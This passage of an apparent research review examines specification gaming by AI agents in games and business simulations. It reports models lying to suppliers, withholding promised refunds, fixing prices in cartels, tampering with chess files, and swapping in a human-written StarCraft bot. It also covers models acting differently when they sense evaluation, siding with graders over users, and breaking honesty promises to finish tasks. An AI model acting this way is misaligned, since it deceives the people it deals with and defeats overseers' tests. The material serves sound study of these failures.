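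Andrews and colleagues also recorded each agent's final score as a share of the winner's, but they consider it a poor measure of strategic competence. The share combines hundreds of decisions in a single number, and it varied about as much between games played by the same model as between models. It also depends on the opponents. An agent that builds a large empire over 326 turns beside a strong rival can get a lower share than one that builds a small empire over 230 turns among weak rivals.

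The paper calls its 23 games a pilot and does not rank the models, since the differences in wins and scores could easily be due to chance. Each game cost between $31 and $229 in model fees. There was no simple scripted player using the same tools, which would have helped to show how much checking is normal. Every agent had the playbook, so the results show how well the models followed advice, not how they would play without it.

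### Which victory the models aim for

An agent can also strongly favor some ways of winning over others. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Civilization V with Vox Populi, a fan-made modification that improves the game's built-in AI. A language model chose which type of victory to pursue, what to research and which general policies to adopt, while the built-in AI moved units and ran cities. The study compared two language models with the built-in AI's own strategy over 2,327 four-player games.

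GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured domination, which means capturing or subjugating every original capital. It spent a share of its time pursuing domination that was 44 percentage points higher than the built-in AI's, and it spent less time on science, diplomacy and culture. GLM-4.6 was more balanced but also leaned towards domination and culture. Compared with the built-in AI, both models chose the Order ideology more often, by about 24 points, and Freedom less often, by 30 to 36 points.

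These preferences did not clearly hurt the models' results. The two models won slightly less often than the built-in AI, by 2.7 and 1.6 percentage points, but both differences could be due to chance. Domination is also one of the game's intended victories, so favouring it is a legitimate style of play. However, the models occasionally made the plain mistake of switching to a strategy meant for winning wars when they were losing. They did this although the prompt told them to avoid wishful thinking, and it hastened their defeat.

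The same group (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later built a benchmark for Civilization V, also called *CivBench* but separate from the one for Civilization VI. They needed a measure of progress because a game with eight players has only one winner. The game's score, the obvious candidate, predicted the winner well only for domination victories. A player about to win through science or culture often does not lead on score.

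Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on games with known winners. On each turn, it compares the players on 23 measures, such as technologies, policies, cities, votes and score, and estimates each player's chance of winning. They average each player's chances over the game, giving later turns more weight, and divide by the strongest player's result. They convert results from many games into ratings, with the built-in AI fixed at 1,500. The network gives a randomly chosen future winner a higher chance than a randomly chosen loser 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for a model based only on the score. The score is therefore informative overall, but it undervalues some routes to victory.

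Across 307 games with seven language models, none was consistently better than the built-in AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 focused most heavily on one type of victory. When it read the full reports itself, it spent 65 percent of its time aiming for a science victory and had a rating of 1,497. When a weaker model summarised part of the reports, that share rose to 78 percent and its rating was 1,398. If the narrower focus contributed to the drop, it was a mistake under the agent's own objective, but the summaries may have hurt its play in other ways. Two copies of Sonnet also often competed for a science victory in the same game, which lowered the chances of both. Sonnet played only 28 games in each set-up, so its ratings may not have settled.

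MiniMax-M2.5 usually aimed for culture, but its rating was highest in games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. It might have chosen the wrong goal, or it might have turned to diplomacy only when its position already favoured that. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by loading the same saved game several times and comparing the responses.

### The closest cases to chasing the score

No game described in these studies clearly shows an agent reaching a high score by neglecting the intended goal. In the 2025 games, both models had slightly higher scores than the built-in AI, relative to the best player, but slightly fewer wins. This is a possible hint of such behavior, because agents that collect points instead of finishing the game would be expected to show the same pattern. But the differences in score could also be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have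 had trouble turning good positions into wins. The comparison used each player's best score, so a player who led for a while and then collapsed still got credit for the lead.

A stronger candidate for specification gaming is a reinforcement-learning agent rather than a language model. Qi and colleagues also trained this agent on full games of Freeciv for more than 2 million steps, and it raised its score mainly by producing units. They call this short-sighted because founding more cities would have brought much faster growth in technology and the economy. The agent may have failed to learn to found more cities because each one lowers the score at first, which would make this a failure of competence.

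That conclusion depends on how long the agent's games lasted. If they usually ended before a new city could return the resources used to found it, producing units may have been the best way to score. That strategy would then count as specification gaming, because Qi and colleagues wanted an agent that could develop a civilisation. Someone could test this by making the trained agent found two extra cities early and seeing whether its final score rises.

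## Simulation tests: running a business to maximise the final bank balance

People who ask someone to make money usually expect honest dealing, even if they never say so. A simulated business can therefore test what an agent does when its score leaves out that expectation. The best-known simulation of this kind comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the original version to measure long-term coherence, meaning a model's ability to keep doing a simple job for a long time without losing track.

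### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a language model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model looks for suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model misses this payment more than ten days in a row. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

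Andon Labs instructs the model to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year", and warns that it will be "judged solely" on the final balance. Unrealised profits don't count, so a good player runs down its stock before the last day, as in other games that count only banked resources. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report on the Anthropic model of that name, quotes a stronger wording: "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". A model could take "whatever it takes" as permission to ignore the ordinary limits of business, which an instruction to maximise profits leaves in place.

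Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record of $5,478 until Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to the Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). The table gives results for some of the models whose conduct Andon Labs has described, mostly in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances are averages of five or six runs, and some of the conduct occurred in games against other models.

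| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about refunds and to suppliers, formed a cartel |
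| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted a cartel |

### Refunds and invented prices

When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 agreed but did not pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters" (TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*). It also told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, although it had been ordering from competitors. According to Claude World, an unofficial site that quotes Andon Labs' report, the false claim won it a 40 percent price cut.

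Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. One example from Opus 5.5 easily meets this standard. The model was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a discount to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the old supplier's price list.

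Andon Labs picked these episodes out of very long records, so they are weak evidence of how often models behave this way. Even a count of runs with at least one lie could mislead. If each message independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a lie, about 86 percent of runs with 4,000 messages would contain at least one.

### Price cartels in the arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that in a July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

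All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. The scoring rewards both the agreement and the undercutting. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers keep to $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and earns $6.50. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent sells all 30 and earns $19.20. If a price war then pushes everyone down to $1.60, each earns $1. Customers pay the most when all three keep to the agreed price, but the score does not take customers' interests into account.

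Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 joined none in its four games, and Andon Labs found about thirty occasions when it considered collusion and rejected it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two models did not face the same rivals.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. However, the share of its emails that were about coordinating was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

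### Did the dishonesty pay?

A model does not have to cheat to do well. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than GPT-6 Sol, which did lie. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) cites OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena with clean tactics.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that still fixed prices but had dropped its predecessors' other misconduct, and it earned much less than Opus 4.7. However, it also had problems that did not come from being honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, paid suppliers roughly twice as much and often left its machine nearly empty. It did better when it reasoned less, possibly because long reasoning filled its memory and forced it to summarise its notes more often.

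Comparing models therefore can't show how much money dishonesty earns, because the models differ in too many other skills. Evidence from within a single run is better. The false soda price clearly saved money. Opus 4.6 wrote in its end-of-year review that avoiding refunds had saved it "hundreds of dollars", which would be at most about an eighth of its average balance. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent vending benchmark, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed, and that some evaluations now trace gains and losses to particular actions. Tracing the effect of every lie and unpaid refund would show how much of a balance depended on them.

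### Was it specification gaming?

One can argue that the models did as they were told. Andon Labs asked for the highest balance, said that nothing else would count, and ran a simulation in which no real customer could lose money. People accept lying in an ordinary game of Diplomacy because deception is part of the game. By this argument, a cartel is just good play, and the fault, if there is one, is in the instruction. The chess tests in which models had access to the computer raise a similar problem of ambiguous instructions.

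The models evidently knew the usual limits on how a vending business can behave. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price-fixing deal and reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 noticed that the arena had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, which suggests that the designers had some standard of fairness in mind. It went ahead with a cartel anyway, because it saw no rule against coordinating prices.

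The second argument seems stronger for invented quotes and broken refund promises, at least if the score is meant to show how well a model would run a business for someone. An owner would hardly need to write down that customers should get the refunds they were promised. But if the score only measures coherence, the objection mostly disappears, because a model that keeps up its lies for a simulated year is coherent. Hard bargaining is acceptable whether the score is meant to measure business ability or coherence.

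Refunds also fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, since they use up money and add nothing to the balance. In a real shop, refunds might bring customers back. Andon Labs' list of the main influences on sales doesn't include the seller's reputation, so refusing refunds in the simulation may have done little to reduce a model's later sales.

### What the models knew about the simulation

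Several models worked out that the business was not real. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 did so, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recalled from the research paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

Identifying the simulation as a test did not help Fable 5.2 much. 新智元 reports that it finished twelfth with $9,628, after treating a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40 percent more than necessary for goods. Andon Labs said the model's caution explained only part of the poor result.

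A model that suspects it is in a simulation may treat customers worse because it thinks they are fake, or better because it thinks someone is grading its behaviour. Opus 4.8 once turned down a cartel because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thought that this model avoided misconduct mainly out of fear of penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. That interpretation relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted as they did.

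In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 and the older Fable 5.1 outside the vending business, on a task with a planted shortcut. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The line did not forbid anything, so Fable 5.2 was probably responding to the idea of being watched. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one task, chosen because the change seemed likely to be revealing.

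Anthropic also looks for such awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The vending results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Running the same models with and without an instruction to deal honestly, and with and without hints that the world is simulated, would help to distinguish obedience, indifference and caution.

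### An older test with points and harms

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark had already compared score and conduct more systematically. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, collected 134 text games in which the player reads a scene, chooses from a list of actions and earns points for achievements such as gaining a throne. A language model labelled the scenes for harms such as deception, physical injury and the pursuit of power. Because the labels cover whole games, the researchers could count each agent's harmful acts rather than look for striking episodes, and they compared the count with a random player's.

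An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise points did more harm than the random player. Agents based on language models behaved better when prompted to act morally, though they generally scored somewhat fewer points. The researchers also reduced the trained agent's harm by adding an "artificial conscience", a separate model that made the agent less likely to choose actions flagged as harmful. They concluded that scoring points and behaving well were somewhat in tension, but that agents could improve at both.

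The strength of this tension depends partly on how the games are written. If a writer makes betrayal the quickest way to the throne, a player who wants points will learn to betray. The same is true of the vending machine simulation, where Andon Labs decided how suppliers respond to a false quote and what happens after a refused refund.

### Simulated and real businesses

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that the simulation does not prove how Opus 5 would act in a live business. A real wholesaler can ask to see a rival's invoice, a customer can dispute a card payment, and a cartel can end in prosecution. These risks might make a model more honest, or only more careful about which lies it tells. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to elicit it, and Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how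 easily others could detect an act, not how much harm it would do.

Simulated profits may also be a poor guide to real ones. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where language models decided what to stock and how much to charge. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' sales at more than $14,000, which is revenue rather than profit.

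In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and run them with real customers. The fifteen businesses listed had made twelve sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. They may have been too new to make a profit.

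## Tests with computer access: models that win outside the rules of the game

The models in the vending simulation could lie to suppliers and refuse refunds, but they couldn't edit their own bank balance. Many other tests give a language-model agent a command line, so it can read files, write programs and run them. If the game runs on the same computer, the agent may be able to tamper with the game itself as well as play it.

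A chess program typically stores the current position, checks that each move the player submits is legal, and then gets the opponent's reply. It checks only submitted moves, so if a player can edit the stored position directly, the program continues from the altered position as if ordinary play had led there. A player with a command line may also be able to weaken the opponent or have another program choose its moves. Using another program's moves is closer to outside help than to tampering, because the moves are legal and the game itself is not altered, but the result no longer measures the player's own skill.

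If only a win scores, breaking the rules is the better strategy whenever it is more likely than ordinary play to produce a win that nobody throws out. Against an equal opponent, a model's chance of winning by ordinary play is about one half, so an unreliable trick isn't worth trying. Against the best chess engines, that chance is close to zero for most language models, so almost any trick is worth trying. Researchers who want to see tampering therefore pick opponents that the model can't beat, and the rates they find are a poor guide to how often it would tamper in games it could win.

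### Chess against a stronger engine

The best-known early test is *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They told agents to win against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, and gave them a command line on the computer that ran the game. In the prompt, they named the game's program and told the agent to look around before starting. They did not mention a tournament or say that the aim was to measure chess skill.

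OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win outside the rules in 37 percent of its games and succeeded in 6 percent. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 percent. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them ordinary play would not work.

The group later tested more models. The finished o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no attempts under the standard prompt, while o3's rate was higher than o1-preview's 37 percent. This drop and rise within one family of models doesn't fit a simple rule that better reasoners tamper more. When the researchers removed the instruction to look around, o3 still tampered, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation.

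### An unwinnable game of tic-tac-toe

Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. The model played X and had to move in this position:

```
O  X  O
X  O  X
.  .  .
```

O threatens to complete both diagonals and X can block only one, so X loses to any competent opponent. The prompt described the game's files and listed six kinds of action, including making a legal move, editing a file and ending the session. The files did not exist and no action was carried out. The model only stated, in a single response, what it would do.

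The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model chose to edit a file, usually the one holding the position.

| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "Will do anything to succeed" | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| An "evil" player who aims to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| Always finds "a creative way to win" | 63 | 80 | 81 |
| Never considers a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 |

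The models hardly ever edited a file when they were told to win, even though they couldn't win otherwise. They did edit one most of the time when they were told that they always find a creative way to win. The three rates for that instruction average 74.7 percent, though Malmqvist gives 77.3 percent in the paper's abstract.

With the last instruction, the models instead ended the session in 51 to 66 percent of answers. Malmqvist suggests that this can count as specification gaming too, but it seems fairer to say that the models did what the instruction implied. Every legal move in this position loses, so a player who never considers a losing move has no move left, and quitting was on the list of actions.

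Malmqvist also links stronger reasoning to more gaming, because o3-mini chose to edit a file about twice as often as o1 overall. This is weak evidence, since o1 is also a reasoning model and only three models were tested. The models also only stated what they would do, which is weaker evidence than doing it. The list of actions suggested editing, and models may answer more freely when it is evident that nothing will run. The comparison between wordings still holds, because the position and the list stayed the same throughout.

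### A borrowed StarCraft bot

In October 2026 a model went outside the expected limits of StarSkirmish, a public contest in which nobody was trying to provoke it to do so. The contest, created by Kai McPheeters, tests language models on *StarCraft: Brood War*, a 1998 expansion of the original *StarCraft* (AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*). According to Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026), each model gets an hour to program a bot in C++. The bots then play one another and bots written by expert human programmers. All the models' bots play as the Protoss faction, on one of three maps, according to the games site Kotaku, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026).

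On Friday 2 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling in a competition against Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. It downloaded Stardust, a Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020. Europa Press describes Stardust as the top human-written bot on the BASIL ranking.

Accounts differ on whether Astra completed the swap. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, writes that Astra "tried to use" Stardust in place of its own bot. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that Astra ran Stardust as its entry. McPheeters' own post fits either version. He wrote that he was rolling back Astra's code "so its not contaminated" and letting Astra continue.

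Spider's Web reports that a few hours after Astra's own code was restored, McPheeters said it could now beat bots in the top category. Europa Press reports that only Pluto was left to beat. On the Sunday, McPheeters asked online whether Astra could avoid "going 0 — 1000", and two hours later he answered that it could not. The opponent isn't named in the posts that Slashdot quotes, but it was presumably Pluto. Astra had apparently improved its own bot enough to beat most of the strong opponents, so it could make progress without borrowing one of their bots.

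It is less clear whether Astra broke a stated rule. Kicevski writes that the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one. That is a natural reading of a contest in which each model has an hour to program, but neither Kicevski nor Europa Press quotes a rule against using other people's code, and human programmers often reuse code. McPheeters' decision to undo the change is the best evidence of the contest's purpose. He evidently wanted to measure what Astra could write, which a win by Stardust would not have shown. On that basis, the swap was an attempt at specification gaming but not tampering, because *StarCraft* itself was unchanged and Stardust plays by its rules.

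Several headlines say that Astra was "frustrated", a word that comes from the press and doesn't appear in McPheeters' quoted posts. Slashdot's headline repeats Kotaku's, and *GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher*, on a French programming site, reports it as hearsay. Losing may well have prompted the download, since an agent whose bot is winning has little reason to replace it. One episode isn't enough to confirm that, or to estimate how often Astra would do the same thing again.

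### "Your ability" or "your own reasoning"

A month later, Hoang ran the same model many times on one chess task, changing only the description of what was being tested (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). Astra played White against a strong engine and sent its moves through a small script. A win scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The prompt said that a programming language and a chess library were available, and the computer had no network access.

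The original wording described Astra as "being evaluated on your ability to play chess". With this wording, Astra used the Stockfish engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

Hoang wondered whether "your ability" was clear enough. OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, so Astra might reasonably count the tools on its computer as part of its ability. The next version said "your own ability" and linked to a short file that defined this as the capacity to do something through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid any tool. In all five games, Astra opened the file first, never used the engine, and lost.

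Hoang then looked for the shortest wording with the same effect, testing 41 versions in three games each and the five most promising in another ten games.

| Description of what the test measures | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition in a file | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning", with no file | 1 of 10 |
| File: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
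| File: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| File: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| File: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The ten new games matter because each of the 41 wordings was first tried in only three games, so those that did best will include some that were lucky. Chance could easily explain the difference between "knowledge" and "reasoning", but the drop from 20 of 20 to 1 of 10 is far too large for that.

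In every version, only a win scored, so Astra traded an almost certain win for an almost certain loss when it left the engine alone. A player that only maximized the stated score would have kept using the engine, however the first paragraph described the test. Astra followed the purpose of the test when the prompt stated it clearly, but when the prompt was ambiguous, it chose the interpretation that let it win.

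### Did anyone forbid it?

People have argued about this kind of test since the Palisade paper. Critics point out that the researchers gave the agent full access to the computer, told it to look around and asked it to win. The agent had no security to break and no tournament to spoil. They argue that a programmer who edits a chess position to see how an engine handles a lost game has not cheated anyone, and that someone locked in a room whose door opens when a chess engine loses would be sensible to change the game file. On this view, a player can know the rules of chess without knowing whether the task is to play chess or to solve a puzzle that includes a chess game.

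One critic compared the models to landscapers hired to clear away branches. If they also demolish a white gazebo, the owner learns something about them, but if they remove an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the owner learns only that the instructions were poor.

Defenders of the test reply that most requests to win at chess do mean playing chess, and that the models know this. Most of the models in the Palisade tests did not tamper under the standard prompt, which suggests that it can be read as a request for ordinary play, though some may have left the files alone only because they had not identified tampering as an option. The defenders' stronger argument is practical. People already give agents a command line and a loosely worded goal, and they can't list everything they don't want, so an assistant isn't much use if it stays within obvious limits only when someone has written them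 down.

Brendan Long made the same objection to Hoang. An experimenter can try many wordings and see which one works, but a user has to know before asking that the AI will do what they meant. Hoang's search took 123 games. Few users would test a request that often, and for many requests even one bad attempt would be unacceptable.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An act can be specification gaming even if the instruction was ambiguous, because the label depends on what the designers intended. But the critics are right that a badly worded task reveals little about the model. Whether the result is a reason to distrust the model depends on whether it knew that the person who set the task would object.

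Hoang wants tests that distinguish a plausible reading of an unclear task from breaking a stated rule. The new wordings help, but they can't fully separate the two, because three kinds of player could all use the engine under the first wording.

| Kind of player | Thinks the tester would accept the engine | Uses it for "your ability" | Uses it for "your own reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the task | Yes | Yes | No |
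| Respects only stated limits | No | Yes | No |
| Puts winning above any limit | No | Yes | Yes |

Astra's games mostly rule out the last kind but don't distinguish between the first two, which is where the critics and defenders disagree. An experiment could distinguish them by giving the original prompt to two groups of copies of the model. One group would play, and the other would be asked whether the person who wrote the prompt would accept a win with an engine. If the second group mostly answers yes, the players probably misread the task. If it mostly answers no and the players use the engine anyway, they ignored a limit they could infer. One of the people involved in the Palisade work has suggested asking models about their interpretation in several ways, since it would be easy to write a leading question.

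Such a study should also include a task in which editing the game is clearly welcome, like the programmer's lost position. A useful assistant would edit the file, and a model that refuses is being timid rather than trustworthy. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because the question suggests to the model that using an engine may be wrong, which it may never consider in the middle of a game.

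Nobody asked Astra to explain how it won, so its silence about the engine may not mean it was hiding anything. Testers could easily add that question after the game. A false answer would be much harder to attribute to ambiguity.

### Siding with the grader

Astra may also have stopped using the engine because it took the phrase "your own reasoning" as a clue to what a grader would accept, rather than because it cared what the user wanted. Both motives lead to the same behavior as long as the grader accepts only what the user wants.

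*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish the two. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The first copy reads that graders reward one thing and that users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite. The second copy reads the reverse. Both copies then do the same task, and the researchers compare their behavior.

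The study used documents because a model may recognize a preference simply stated in its prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. The documents described two opposed parties because describing one had not been enough in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favored a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

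In one of their tasks, the model must either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish some coding work. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint (saved version) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
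|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | 24% | 9% |

Both checkpoints broke more promises in the first row than in the second, the opposite of what a model that followed its leadership would do. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at a rate close to 87 percent before it read any documents, so learning that graders reward finishing didn't make it dishonest. It did become honest as a result of learning that graders reward honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the work finished. A model like this may therefore behave well in a test only because it thinks the test rewards good behaviour.

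The promise is a single task with two checkpoints. For a broader measure, Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding evaluations and matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. If *R* is the share of solutions that use double quotes, their measure of how far a model sides with the grader is

logit *R*(grader prefers double) − logit *R*(grader prefers single),

where the other party always prefers the opposite, and logit *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). This scale keeps the measure from bunching up when a model nearly always or hardly ever does something. On the same scale, the gap in broken promises rises from about 0.75 to 4.2.

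Averaged over the 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, though the trend was much stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gap changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership. This comparison is the best reason to think the training increased attention to graders in particular. If later checkpoints had simply accepted everything they read more readily, the other gaps should have grown too.

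The researchers also checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. Another version, trained to cheat on tests, shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

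These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader, but they come mostly from one training run on coding tasks, without the safety training that a released model would normally get. There are signs of something similar in a report by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues. A monitor of the model's internal activity found traces of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. However, a model can notice a grader without obeying it, and nobody has yet applied the two-copy method to a strategy game.

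It would suit Hoang's chess task well. One copy of Astra would read that graders count any win while users want the model to choose its own moves, and the other would read the reverse. Both would then get the original prompt about "your ability". If only the first copy used the engine, Astra would be following the grader. If only the second did, Astra would be following the user, and the engine use in Hoang's first 20 games would look much more like an honest misreading.

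## Design studies: changing the score, the rules or the training

A designer who dislikes a winning strategy can change the rules, change the score, limit how hard the player optimises, or have the player treat the score as uncertain. The Traveller organisers changed their rules after Eurisko's first win, but a new fleet won the next year. Searching for such fleets before publishing the rules would have helped them, and designers can now use programs to do this.

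### Playtesting by program

In the board game Ticket to Ride, players collect cards to claim railway routes between cities. De Mesentier Silva, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *AI-based playtesting of contemporary board games*, analysed it using four programs with different playing styles. Which styles did well depended on the map, the rule variant and the number of players. If one style had won everywhere, that would have suggested a degenerate strategy. The programs also reached two kinds of position that the rules did not cover.

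Later projects searched for better game components. In *Evolving Maps and Decks for Ticket to Ride*, the same group used simulated evolution to find decks of cards that make the cities about equally desirable. In *Artificial Intelligence Approaches to Build Ticket to Ride Maps*, Smith and Anton built boards designed to produce a chosen win rate between four programs, one of which exploits long routes. Such methods can only detect strategies that one of the programs plays, so a style that nobody had programmed could still win on every board.

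### Tuning a small empire game

In *RuleSmith* (2026), the test players are language models, which read the rulebook and need no training on the game. The test game, CivMini, has two sides on a 7×7 grid. The Empire has farmers, who gather resources, and soldiers, who fight. The Nomads have only cavalry, which moves twice as far per turn and earns resources by killing. A side wins by destroying the enemy city. If both cities are standing after 16 turns, the side with the higher score wins. The score is a weighted sum of resources, battles won and surviving units.

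The search could change 12 numbers:

- the starting resources, the farmers' yield and the Nomads' income per kill,
- the damage and health of soldiers and cavalry,
- the price of a unit on each side,
- the three weights in the score.

These allow about 19 billion different sets of rules. If *E*, *N* and *D* are the shares of games that end in an Empire win, a Nomad win and a draw, the search tries to minimise

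|*E* − 0.5| + |*N* − 0.5| + 0.5*D*.

This is 0 if each side wins half the games and 1 if one side wins them all.

The main search method, Bayesian optimisation, suits problems where each test is slow and noisy. It starts with ten random sets of rules, and a small language model, InternVL3.5-8B, plays both sides in 16 games under each set. A statistical model then predicts how imbalanced untried sets of rules would be and how uncertain each prediction is. The search tries the set with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, with up to 64 games for sets that look promising. One search tried 100 sets of rules in about 3,500 games.

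Under the researchers' first version of the rules, the Empire won every game. Under the default rules in their released code, it won 11.3 percent of 300 games. After tuning, it won 51 percent of 100 new games and 47.6 percent of another 500. After three independent searches, it won 51.7, 49.3 and 52.7 percent of games, with 300 games played for each search.

In the first version, cavalry did 1 point of damage and soldiers had 13 health, so killing a soldier took 13 attacks, while killing a cavalry unit took 3. In the tuned version, both took 3. The search also raised the price of cavalry from 3 to 8. The search changed nearly everything at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change mattered.

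Another search, which used a different method to choose what to try next, appeared to find perfectly balanced rules, but the Empire won 57.7 percent of 300 new games played under them. A search that keeps the best result from many small batches of games tends to pick a lucky one. The batch result is itself a proxy for balance, so designers should always check the chosen rules with new games.

### Balance for whom?

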